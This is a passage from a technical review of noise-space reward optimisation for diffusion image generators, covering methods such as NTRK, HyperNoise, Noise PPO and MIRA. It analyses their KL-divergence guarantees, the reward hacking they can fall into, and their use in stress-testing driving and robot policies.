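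Results on other generators are harder to interpret. On SANA-Sprint, the Aesthetic Score rose from 6.79 to 8.16, compared with 7.61 for the best penalty, and the held-out rewards barely moved. On SD-Turbo, the score rose from 4.19 to 8.57, but the images started with an ImageReward of −2.28, so they were evidently very poor and almost any change would have improved them.

Block size matters mainly when the blocks are large. Blocks of 8, 16 and 32 gave Aesthetic Scores of 8.59, 8.91 and 9.08. A single block covering the whole spectrum gave 7.88 and lowered HPSv2 to 0.262, because fixing only the totals lets a few frequencies dominate.

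Hwang and Sung also measured how far the optimised images were from ordinary ones, using FID, a distance between two sets of images based on the features that a recognition network extracts. Two ordinary sets were 14.5 apart, while the optimised set was about 26.8 from the ordinary images made with the same starting noise. They attribute the shift to the reward improving the images, but drift away from the training distribution could also raise FID.

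### Putting the reward into the sampler's noise

All these runs used generators that need at most a few steps. If a generator takes 25 steps, each update to its starting noise requires 25 network evaluations. Using the reward gradient during a single sampling run takes less compute.

At each step, a stochastic sampler computes

x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) + σ_t·ε,

where μ(x_t) is the partly denoised image and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The network can also estimate the finished image at this point, so a reward model can score the estimate and supply a gradient g. The usual form of guidance adds this gradient to the mean:

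x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) + λ_t·g + σ_t·ε.

*NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) points out that this distorts the noise. Subtracting μ(x_t) and dividing by σ_t should give standard Gaussian noise ε, but now gives ε + (λ_t/σ_t)·g. Any pattern in the gradient g therefore appears in the noise, and the distortion can accumulate over many steps.

Their alternative, the Noise-Tilted Reverse Kernel (NTRK), keeps μ(x_t) and replaces ε with a mixture:

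ε′ = √ρ·w + √(1−ρ)·ε.

Here w is the gradient after whitening, which alters it to look like random noise, and ρ sets the strength of the guidance. If two independent standard Gaussian vectors are added with weights a and b, each entry of the sum has variance a² + b². The weights here are √ρ and √(1−ρ) because their squares add up to 1, so mixing two such vectors would again give standard Gaussian noise.

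But w is not an independent Gaussian draw. Once the current image is known, the gradient is fixed, and so is w. The mixture then has mean √ρ·w and variance 1 − ρ, so the next image is

x_(t−1) = [μ(x_t) + σ_t√ρ·w] + σ_t√(1−ρ)·ε.

In this form, NTRK also shifts the mean. Unlike ordinary guidance, it uses a shift that looks like noise and shrinks the random part to compensate, which keeps the norm right. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting step doesn't exactly match the original sampler's distribution.

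The mismatch is large. If w has the norm of typical noise, the KL divergence of the new step from the original is −(D/2)·log(1−ρ). For FLUX with ρ = 0.3, as in the main image experiments, this is about 11,700 nats per step. A single mixed vector can pass every test for Gaussian noise, but its correlation with w is about 0.55, whereas a genuine draw's correlation would be within about 0.01 of zero.

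### How the whitening works

The whitening operator changes only values outside the range expected of genuine noise. It cuts the vector into small tiles, of 4 or 64 entries for FLUX, and sorts the entries within each tile. It then compares the largest entries of all the tiles with each other, then the second largest, and so on. It uses tiles because clipping a sorted list of all the entries would correct the histogram but leave a checkerboard pattern in place.

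For example, when genuine noise is divided into tiles of four, the median of the tiles' largest entries is about 1.0. If all the big values were in one corner, the largest entry in most tiles would be too small. The operator moves each value into its 99.99% range for genuine noise, then puts the entries back in their original places.

It applies similar corrections to the average of each tile and to the spread of values within it. It then repeats the process on a Fourier transform of the vector and on repeated sums and differences of pairs of entries. Both transforms are rotations, so the same ranges apply. The corrections run in sequence, so a later one can partly undo an earlier one, and the output may not pass every test at once.

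Using ranges instead of exact targets leaves genuine noise almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between the noise and its whitened version is above 0.99999, where 1 means the same direction. For the block projection of Hwang and Sung, the lowest similarity in a million draws was 0.988, which moves a FLUX vector with norm 256 a distance of about 40. Blocks of genuine noise vary around their averages, and exact conditions remove that variation.

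Whitening adds 7.8% to the time per step on FLUX and 1.9% on the video generator Wan2.1.

### Twenty-five evaluations against five hundred

Hwang and colleagues tested NTRK on FLUX with 25 sampling steps and the Aesthetic Score as the reward. One run, with 25 network evaluations, raised the average score from 6.03 to 7.45. The best competing method, SVDD, reached 7.14 with 500 evaluations by drawing several candidates at each step and keeping the best. DNO reached 6.77 with the same number of evaluations. Running NTRK 20 times and keeping the best image raised its score to 7.97.

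The evaluation count excludes the backward passes that NTRK needs to compute gradients. SVDD needs no backward passes, so NTRK's speedup over SVDD is less than twentyfold, though it should still be large.

To test the whitening operator, they kept everything else the same and replaced it with simpler ones:

| Operator applied to the gradient | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
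| No guidance | 6.03 | 21.44 | 0.276 | 1.05 |
| None (raw gradient) | 6.24 | 22.07 | 0.298 | 1.29 |
| Rescaling to the right norm | 7.10 | 21.47 | 0.279 | 0.89 |
| Block projection | 7.21 | 21.74 | 0.290 | 1.14 |
| Full whitening | 7.45 | 22.00 | 0.293 | 1.26 |

Full whitening beat both rescaling and the block projection on every score, which is good evidence that the statistics of the added vector matter. However, the raw gradient had the best held-out rewards in the table, probably because it was small and provided little guidance. If so, the mixture contained too little noise and its norm was too low, yet the images improved. Some departures from typical noise may therefore be harmless or even helpful.

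The tile sorting accounted for most of the improvement, giving an Aesthetic Score of 7.34 by itself. Adding the tile averages and spreads raised this to 7.46 but lowered ImageReward from 1.14 to 1.06. Adding the rotations then raised ImageReward to 1.26 with almost no change in the Aesthetic Score.

The method's limit is clearer at ρ = 1, where the sampler adds only the whitened gradient and no fresh noise. The Aesthetic Score rose to 7.76, but ImageReward fell to 0.96, below its value without guidance, and the other held-out rewards were also lower than at ρ = 0.3. The same operator had whitened every added vector, so passing the operator's tests was not enough to protect image quality.

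A rough calculation by Hwang and colleagues suggests why. If the reward is locally linear, it depends only on the noise component along the gradient. The largest such component among K random draws is about √(2 log K). If the whitened gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the original, then ρ = 0.01 is equivalent to choosing the best of about 26 draws, and ρ = 0.1 to the best of about 10¹⁴. The linear assumption surely fails long before that, but even moderate guidance can select noise that random sampling would almost never produce.

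In the counting experiment, strong guidance made images score almost perfectly on the learned reward, but much of that apparent precision did not carry over to a second counting network. The task was to generate a specified number of objects, up to 90, and the reward came from a counting network called T2I-Count. With 1,000 evaluations, NTRK cut that network's average loss from 16.4 to 0.045. Measured by CountGD, a different counting network, the average error was 2.3 objects, and only 37.5% of images matched the requested number exactly. This was still better than any rival, and far better than the original error of 16.7.

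On video, NTRK raised the target reward from −0.40 to 3.47, while ordinary guidance reached −0.13. Six held-out measures of motion, appearance and consistency changed by at most 0.02, which rules out obvious damage on those measures but gives little independent evidence that the videos improved.

### Training a network to supply the noise

Optimising noise for each image repeats much the same work every time. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, instead train a network once to improve any noise vector it receives. The method, HyperNoise, comes from largely the same team as ReNO. The network f computes a correction, and the frozen generator M starts from z + f(z). Training minimises

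average over z of [½‖f(z)‖² − r(M(z + f(z)))].

The first term measures how much the network changes the noise, so it is smallest when the network makes no change. It looks like the likelihood penalty that shrinks noise towards zero, but it applies to the correction instead of the noise itself.

This term approximates a KL divergence. A trained network turns random inputs into a whole distribution of outputs, so it avoids the difficulty that a single optimised vector has no distribution. The exact divergence from standard Gaussian noise is

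KL = average of [½‖f(z)‖² + Tr(J) − log|det(I + J)|],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, Tr(J) is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the determinant measures how f stretches or compresses volumes. If f added the same vector to every z, J would be zero and the short form would be exact.

Otherwise the error depends on L, the largest factor by which f can magnify a small change in its input. Eyring and colleagues prove that for L < 1 the error is at most D·(−log(1−L) − L), which is roughly DL²/2 when L is small. Stable Diffusion's noise has D = 16,384 entries, so the bound is about 88 nats at L = 0.1 and less than 1 nat at L = 0.01. The approximation is therefore only guaranteed to be good if the correction varies very slowly with the noise. It is exact at the start of training, when f(z) = 0.

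The KL divergence between the new and original noise is also an upper bound on the divergence between the new and original images, for any generator. This is because passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the divergence between them, a result called the data processing inequality. Neither gradient preconditioning nor NTRK gives a comparable bound.

The bound is also fairly tight if training works as intended. A network that makes no correction has zero penalty, so a trained network that improves the objective has an average penalty no larger than its gain in reward. If the reward rises by 5, the typical correction has a length of at most about 3.2, compared with a norm of 128 for Stable Diffusion's noise.

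Eyring and colleagues build f from the generator by adding small trainable matrices to its frozen weights (LoRA). They train it on about 70,000 prompts, without images, using the same four rewards as ReNO. Hwang and Sung estimate that this kind of training takes tens of GPU hours. The table gives average GenEval scores, with the time per image in brackets.

| Generator | Unaided | HyperNoise | Best-of-n | ReNO |
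|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

HyperNoise gets about half of ReNO's improvement in a small fraction of the time per image. GenEval is independent of the rewards and its prompts didn't appear in training, so these gains are probably real.

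Fine-tuning the generator on the same rewards worked less well than HyperNoise. It lowered SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 with one sampling step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four, while HyperNoise raised the scores to 0.75 and 0.77. A simpler test rewarded redness (the red channel minus the average of green and blue). The fine-tuned generator stopped producing natural images, whereas HyperNoise made them redder with little loss of ImageReward. However, the fine-tuning apparently had no equivalent KL penalty, because the divergence between image distributions is too hard to compute for these generators. The comparison therefore shows the value of a usable penalty more than any special advantage of changing the noise.

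### Learning from scores alone

HyperNoise needs gradients through both the reward model and the generator. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward model's scores. Its method, Noise PPO, trains a network that takes the prompt and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each noise entry. The sampler then draws its starting noise from these Gaussians.

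Training draws noise, generates an image from it and scores the image. A second network predicts the usual score for the prompt. The update makes similar noise more likely if the image scores higher than predicted, and less likely if it scores lower. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change these probabilities.

The objective also includes a KL penalty that keeps the learned Gaussian close to the standard one. For each noise entry, this penalty has the same form as the KL penalty on a single noise vector, but it is exact here because the learned distribution is actually Gaussian.

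Miao and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, which favours more varied noise. Without the reward term, the optimal variance would be 1 + γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ is the weight on the KL penalty and γ₂ is the weight on the bonus. The bonus therefore moves the noise slightly away from the standard Gaussian.

The noise network has about 187 million parameters. Miao and colleagues trained it on 10,000 prompts with a four-step generator derived from Stable Diffusion v1.5, using the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards. On a benchmark of 1,632 new prompts, the Aesthetic Score rose from 5.86 to 5.88, PickScore from 21.89 to 22.00, and HPSv2 from 27.54 to 27.70 (HPSv2 scores here are multiplied by 100, unlike those above). A version that didn't start from standard Gaussian noise reached a higher Aesthetic Score, 5.96, but its HPSv2 was only 27.55.

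These gains are very small, and they are in the scores the network was trained to raise. One likely reason they are so small is that the network receives only the prompt, so it must use the same Gaussian for every image of "a dog in a park", while HyperNoise can correct each noise vector. The advantage over standard noise also shrank as Miao and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps.

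## Does typical noise guarantee a faithful image?

All of these methods constrain the noise, on the assumption that ordinary noise gives ordinary images. Zhai and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that a diffusion model can turn a tiny change in the noise into a large change in the image, so constraining the noise isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Their method, MIRA, tries to penalise changes in the generated images instead.

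### Nearby noise and typical noise

Zhai and colleagues show images that differ markedly although the prompt is the same and the noise almost identical. They support this with a toy sampler that works on single numbers. Each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ²:

x_(t−1) = θ·xₜ + εₜ.

After T steps, two starting values z₁ and z₂ lead to two Gaussian distributions of outputs, and the divergence between them is

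KL = (z₁ − z₂)² · θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1)).

The factor θ stands for the network's weights. Zhai and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large, so no single bound covers every generator. But θ is fixed for any particular generator, and the divergence then shrinks with the square of the distance between the starting values. With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and 100 steps, changing the starting value by 0.001 moves the average output by about 14. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 30,000, so the divergence is only about 10⁻⁷.

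A bigger problem is that the penalties don't measure closeness to the starting vector. Zhai and colleagues describe DNO as limiting the size of the noise updates, but the penalty that Tang and colleagues use in DNO doesn't include the starting vector. Two independent FLUX noise vectors are both typical, yet they are about 362 apart, further than either is from zero. Conversely, adding 0.05 to every entry moves a FLUX vector by only 12.8 but puts its mean almost 13 standard errors from zero.

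Ordinary sampling gives a different image for every noise vector, and all of them may match the prompt, so a different image isn't necessarily a worse one. Showing that typical noise is an inadequate safeguard requires finding typical noise that gives bad images.

### A guarantee for distributions

The divergence between two distributions of images is at most the divergence between the noise distributions that produced them, however sensitive the generator is. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Eyring and colleagues use to justify HyperNoise.

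The same inequality also limits how often the images can fail. Suppose the generator gives a bad image for a share p of ordinary noise and a share q of the new noise. Treating "is this image bad?" as one more function of the noise gives

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(new noise ‖ Gaussian noise).

If p is 1%, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows a failure rate of about 8%, and 1 nat allows about 36%. At 4.6 nats (log 100), every image could be bad. The guarantee is therefore real but weak. HyperNoise can accept a divergence of about 5 nats in return for a reward gain of 5, and at that divergence the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate.

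Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, start from the noise distribution with the best balance of reward and KL divergence:

q*(z) ∝ p(z)·exp(r(M(z))/α),

where p is the Gaussian density and α is the weight on the divergence. The exponential factor depends on z only through the image M(z), so all noise vectors that give the same image become more or less likely by the same factor. Passing q* through the generator therefore gives exactly the generator's usual distribution of images, reweighted by exp(r/α). The KL divergence is the same for the noise and the images, so nothing is lost by working with noise. An image that the generator never makes gets no probability. A bad image that it does make becomes more likely if the reward model overrates it.

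Noise Policy Optimization trains a second network to turn Gaussian noise into an approximation of q*. It raised SD-Turbo's average Aesthetic Score from 6.09 to 6.46 at 0.15 seconds per image. Best-of-32 reached 6.57 but took 2.5 seconds.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) proves a bound on the divergence for another learned correction, which preserves the norm of the noise. The network sets the mean μ of a random Gaussian step with fixed variance σ². A step with mean zero would leave the noise distribution unchanged, so the divergence is at most the average of ‖μ‖²/(2σ²). Unlike HyperNoise's approximation, this bound doesn't require the correction to vary slowly with the noise.

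None of these guarantees covers a single optimised vector. If we treat the vector as a distribution concentrated at one point, its divergence from the Gaussian is infinite, so the inequality holds but gives no useful bound. Passing a test for typical noise doesn't guarantee a faithful image either. Suppose 99% of genuine draws pass the test and the generator fails on 1% of all draws. A random draw that passes then gives a bad image at most about 1% of the time. But an optimiser doesn't choose at random, so it can pick one of the failures.

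A single optimised vector is guaranteed to give a good image only if every vector that satisfies the constraint does; nearly every vector isn't enough. One could instead apply the inequality to the whole procedure, by drawing many starting vectors, optimising each and treating the results as a distribution. But that would require estimating how far the distribution diverges from Gaussian noise in tens of thousands of dimensions, and a few tests on each vector don't provide such an estimate.

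### Bad images from ordinary noise

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures directly in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They used prompts such as "A photo of a cat" and optimised the noise so that image classifiers would no longer detect a cat. The search could change each noise entry by at most 1. They then asked people whether the image really failed to match its prompt, and tested whether the noise still looked Gaussian.

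The search had its own version of reward hacking, because an image can fool a classifier while still showing a perfectly good cat. In 40 trials on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed only 32.5% of the failures. After Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained on the outlines of objects, the figure rose to 77.5%. The main experiment gave these results:

| Generator and search | Failures confirmed by people | Failures with non-Gaussian noise |
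|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary gradient search | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, their search | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd, their search | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE, their search | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL, their search | 85.0% | 7.4% |

One of their tests for Gaussian values would reject 5% of genuine draws, so the last column is low for all four generators under their search. The failed images were either distorted or looked natural but showed only the background in which the object usually appears. The second kind resembles the picture without a fly that DNO produced for Zhai and colleagues.

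These results don't prove that the noise was typical, because Liu and colleagues tested only its values, mean and variance. Gaussian noise whose positive and negative values alternate in a checkerboard pattern would pass all three tests. The search may have left a spatial pattern that a test of the spectrum would have detected.

Liu and colleagues also found that the distorted images come from connected regions of noise rather than isolated points. They infer that random sampling would reach these regions with meaningful probability. But in high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still have almost no probability. For example, a box that covers 90% of the probability along each of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 noise entries contains about one draw in 10^750.

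Their best evidence comes from random sampling without any search. They took five kinds of object that their search had shown to be fragile and generated images from fresh Gaussian noise with the simplest prompt. The images were unrelated to the prompt 2.7% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE. These aren't typical failure rates, because the objects were chosen for being difficult, but they show that ordinary noise can give an unfaithful image.

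Later work describes the same problem in terms of good and bad seeds, where a seed is the number that determines which noise the sampler draws. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some noise produces images that match the prompt even under weak text guidance, while other noise produces images that drift off the subject even under strong guidance. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) lists missing objects, missing parts and misplaced or overlapping objects among the usual failures. Seeds also affect style. *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) cites a study by Xu and co-authors in which certain seeds consistently led to particular visual patterns.

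*Golden RPG* (2026) adds that some seeds are systematically better than others for a given prompt. A Gaussianity penalty can't account for this because it depends only on z, whereas faithfulness depends on both z and the prompt. If the same vector produces a good image of a cat but a bad one of an umbrella, a test that doesn't use the prompt must accept or reject the vector for both.

So Zhai and colleagues are right that typical noise doesn't guarantee a faithful image, although their toy sampler doesn't show it. Some typical noise vectors produce much better images than others, which also explains why noise optimisation can improve images without leaving typical noise.

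### MIRA's penalty

MIRA minimises

−r(x₀) + β·KL(p(x₀|z) ‖ p(x₀|z₀)),

where x₀ is the image, z₀ the starting noise, z the optimised noise and β the weight on the penalty. The penalty compares the images that a stochastic sampler could make from z with those it could make from z₀.

Nobody can compute this divergence directly for real images. Zhai and colleagues first replace it with the divergence between whole sampling paths, from the first noisy image to the finished one. This is at least as large, again by the data processing inequality. They then approximate the path divergence using scores. The score s(xₜ) is the gradient of the log-density at the noisy image xₜ, and the diffusion network supplies it, because it is the network's noise estimate multiplied by a negative factor. The resulting stand-in is the average over paths of

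Σₜ σₜ²·(‖s(xₜ|z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ|z)‖²),

where σₜ is the amount of noise added at step t.

The algorithm runs the sampler once from z₀ and records the sum S₀ = Σσₜ²‖s(xₜ)‖². In each iteration it generates an image from the current z, computes the same sum S along the new path, and takes a gradient step to reduce

−r(x₀) + β(S₀ − S).

S₀ is constant, so it does not affect the gradient. MIRA is therefore equivalent to maximising r + βS, and z₀ only sets where the search begins. The penalty favours paths with large scores, whether or not they lead to images like the original.

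A true KL divergence is never negative, but S₀ − S is negative whenever S is larger than S₀. Zhai and colleagues attribute small negative values to sampling error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss keeps falling past zero as S rises. They leave the tightness of the approximation to future work.

The derivation has a further problem. A sampling step has the form xₜ = μ + σₜεₜ, and Zhai and colleagues approximate the score by −(xₜ − μ)/σₜ², which equals −εₜ/σₜ. With this substitution, σₜ²‖s‖² equals ‖εₜ‖², the squared norm of the noise added at that step. Taken literally, their image-space penalty would be another penalty on the noise, and it would favour noise with too large a norm. The penalty doesn't reduce to this if the scores come from the network, but the derivation then no longer shows that the stand-in is an upper bound.

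If z is only the starting noise, there is no need for a stand-in. Each later step depends only on the current noisy image, so the two path distributions differ only in their first step. The path divergence is exactly

‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²),

where μ(z) is the average result of the first step from z and σ² is the variance of the noise added there. This can't be negative, and the sampler already computes μ(z). It also confirms that, for a given stochastic sampler with a smooth first step, sufficiently close noise does lead to close distributions of images.

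In their experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues optimise the noise at every step, as DNO does. The full set of noise vectors determines the image, so each distribution in MIRA's loss puts all its probability on a single image. The divergence is then zero if the two images are identical and infinite otherwise, so it can't measure gradual drift. MIRA may still work, but only experiments can provide evidence that it does.

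MIRA-DPO extends the method to rewards without gradients. It keeps two noise vectors, generates an image from each, and uses the reward only to decide which image wins. It then minimises

−log σ(β[(S₀ − S) for the winner − (S₀ − S) for the loser]),

where σ is the logistic function. This lowers S for the winner and raises it for the loser. The winner therefore moves in the direction that MIRA penalises, and the only restraint is that the logistic function flattens as the gap grows. The gradient contains no information about what would improve the reward, beyond which image won. Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA-DPO by rewarding small JPEG files. For prompts asking for a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, DNO's images became almost blank, while MIRA-DPO kept the animals recognisable. Two examples can't show how reliable the method is.

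### MIRA's results

Zhai and colleagues compared optimised images with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. They used CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA, so MIRA's images stayed much closer to the generator's usual output.

People also preferred MIRA's images. One hundred volunteers compared images made from the same prompts, and chose MIRA over DNO 80.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the Aesthetic Score as the reward, but only 55.8% of the time on the larger generator SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward. On SDXL-Turbo, MIRA beat ReNO 63.4% of the time. These studies used at most 50 images per method, so the standard error from the choice of prompts alone could be as large as 7 percentage points. The SDXL result is therefore compatible with no difference. The SDXL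 comparison also used a different reward and different prompts, so it isn't clear which change reduced MIRA's lead.

MIRA also raised the rewards much less than DNO. Each reward column in this table shows the reward that the methods optimised.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.04 min | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.39 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
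| Best-of-50 | 1.64 min | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| DNO | 5 min | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 0.945 | 1.044 |
| MIRA | 5 min | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 0.805 | 0.894 |

On all three learned rewards, best-of-50 scored higher than MIRA in a third of the time. MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.28, so it isn't surprising that its images stayed close to the originals or that people preferred them to DNO's heavily optimised ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the search early would also give a better match to the prompt and a lower reward. They don't compare MIRA and DNO at the same reward, so much of MIRA's advantage on the Aesthetic Score may come from optimising less.

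The case for MIRA is stronger when the reward is brightness or darkness. On these, it achieved about 85% of DNO's reward, far more than best-of-50 did. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 78% of the time for brightness and 64% for darkness. However, GPT-4o had instructions to avoid vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and harsh lighting, and these instructions favour lightly optimised images.

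Zhai and colleagues also gave MIRA the same running time as methods that keep several candidate images and select among them during sampling. One of these, DAS, runs eight candidates in parallel and needed 24 GB of memory, compared with 9 GB for MIRA. MIRA won 80.0% of comparisons with DAS on brightness and 77.8% on darkness. On the Aesthetic Score, a learned reward, it won only 37.8% against DAS (17 of 45 prompts) and 53.3% against best-of-50. For a learned reward, selecting among ordinary samples may therefore work at least as well as penalising changes in the image.

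In one further experiment, the reward rose with the number of sampling steps for DNO but not for MIRA. Zhai and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of reward hacking, but it need not be one. More steps give DNO more noise values to adjust, which would raise the reward even if the reward model had no flaws.

### Keeping the generator's weights close

The constraint can also apply to the generator itself. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, train a four-step generator by maximising rewards, without using any images as training data. They first called their method R0 and later Reward-Instruct. It starts from a pretrained diffusion model and adds the penalty

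‖W − W₀‖²,

where W are the generator's current weights and W₀ the original ones. They can also restrict training to small added matrices (LoRA), and they vary how much fresh noise enters at each sampling step.

Earlier methods kept a fast generator close to the original diffusion model with a distillation loss, which compares their outputs. Luo and colleagues found that in one such method, Diff-Instruct++, the reward's gradient was much larger than the distillation loss's. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, both Diff-Instruct++ and a similar method, RG-LCM, collapsed and produced badly distorted images, while Reward-Instruct still produced reasonable ones.

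They also measured FID, the distance between image sets, from the generated images to real photographs. For generators based on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the results were:

| Generator | Steps | FID | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| RG-LCM | 4 | 52.0 | 31.4 | 0.67 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 4 | 55.5 | 31.8 | 0.72 |
| Reward-Instruct | 4 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 1.22 |
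| Reward-Instruct with rewards at intermediate steps | 4 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 1.27 |

Reward-Instruct stayed much closer to real photographs than the competing methods while scoring higher on both reward models, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. These scores aren't independent checks, though, because Luo and colleagues train on rewards of this kind. In the last two rows, higher rewards come with a larger distance from photographs, which is the usual trade-off. Luo and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and the methods differ in several ways besides the weight penalty.

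The most direct evidence for the weight penalty is a set of example images. Without the penalty, the generator easily collapsed even when Luo and colleagues optimised several rewards together. The generator received fresh Gaussian noise throughout, so typical noise does not prevent collapse once the weights can change. The penalty was not enough on its own, because optimising a single reward still produced oversaturated colours. They reduced the oversaturation by combining rewards, as ReNO does.

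Distance between weights is only a rough measure of distance between image distributions. For small changes to the weights, the KL divergence between the original and new image distributions grows with the square of the change, at a rate that depends on the direction of the change. Squared distance between weights treats all directions alike, so it can penalise a large harmless change more than a small damaging one. Restricting the change to LoRA matrices doesn't solve this. The fine-tuned generator that did worse than HyperNoise also used LoRA.

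Freezing the weights avoids the problem, and Shin and colleagues found that it also preserved quality better. When they fine-tuned SANA-Sprint using Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the generator's weights, the target rewards rose with four sampling steps, but ImageReward and image variety fell substantially. Noise Policy Optimization raised the same rewards with smaller losses. In a test on protein structures, the generator trained with Flow-GRPO produced none that a designed amino-acid sequence could plausibly fold into, while Noise Policy Optimization still yielded many. The comparison didn't include Reward-Instruct, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning with a weight penalty would have preserved quality equally well.

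## Can the same constraint make stress tests of robots and vehicles realistic?

Noise optimisation usually searches for good outputs, whereas a stress test searches for bad ones, such as a robot spilling a cup or a car crashing, so that engineers can fix the cause. Leaving the training distribution is just as much a problem in a stress test, because engineers learn nothing from a crash that could never happen.

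### Likely failures and learned traffic

In a simulator, some failure is almost always reachable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which nobody could avoid. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure. The tester specifies a probability distribution for the disturbances x, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other vehicles, and the search solves

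maximise p(x₁, …, x_T), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances step by step, without access to the internals of the system being tested. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

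This objective maximises density, so if the disturbances are independent standard Gaussians, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared disturbances. With a few physical disturbances, this is useful because it is roughly the gentlest push that causes a crash. With a million noise values, the objective would pull the noise towards the zero vector.

A likely failure can still be uninformative. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to return unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kinds. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

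Someone also has to write down how other drivers behave. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, learn this from recorded traffic instead. Their method, STRIVE, trains a generator that turns one short vector per vehicle into that vehicle's path over the next six seconds. It also learns a Gaussian distribution for each vector, given the road and the traffic so far. The search starts from a real scene and changes the vectors until another vehicle hits the car under test, while paying the penalty

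(1/N) Σ γᵢ · (−log p(zᵢ)),

where zᵢ is the vector for vehicle i and N the number of vehicles. The weight γᵢ is near 1 for most vehicles but near 0 for the one closest to causing a collision. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty this way because their training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it difficult to cause one. The constraint is therefore weakest for the vehicle whose behaviour matters most. That vehicle still has to move like a car, because the generator's output passes through a simple model of vehicle motion.

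STRIVE then runs a second optimisation to search for a path that would have avoided the crash, and discards the scene if it finds none. In tests on a rule-based driving program, the share of scenes with a collision rose from 1.2% to 27.4%, and 86.8% of those collisions were avoidable.

Rempe and colleagues also built a baseline that directly optimises the acceleration of one chosen vehicle, without the learned traffic model. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the attacking vehicle accelerated about half as hard on average with STRIVE (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). So the learned model made the accidents more realistic even with the relaxed penalty.

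The generated scenes also exposed a trade-off in the driving program. When Rempe and colleagues tuned its settings on ordinary and generated scenes together, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on held-out generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. When they gave the program separate settings for dangerous situations, the rate returned to 4.6% on ordinary scenes and was 54.3% on generated ones.

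### The worst plausible video

STRIVE represents traffic as paths on a map, so it can't test whether a robot will spill coffee beans. Video world models are more general. They take recent camera frames and a planned sequence of actions, and generate a video of what might happen next. Engineers can use them to test a policy, the program that turns a robot's observations into actions, without running the robot. Yang reports in *WorldGym* that policies' success rates inside such a model correlate highly with those in the real world.

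The same actions can lead to different outcomes, and a few random videos can easily miss a rare one. StressDream, the method of Seo and colleagues, searches for the bad outcomes by optimising the noise. If V(z, a) is the video that the model generates from noise z and actions a, and C measures how bad the outcome is, the full problem is

minimise over a [ maximise over z C(V(z, a)) ].

The inner search finds the worst future for a given plan, and the outer search picks the plan whose worst future is least bad. This works only if z stays typical, because if atypical noise could produce a crash after any plan, every plan would look equally dangerous. StressDream contributes the inner search. For the outer search, Seo and colleagues compare or reweight recorded action sequences.

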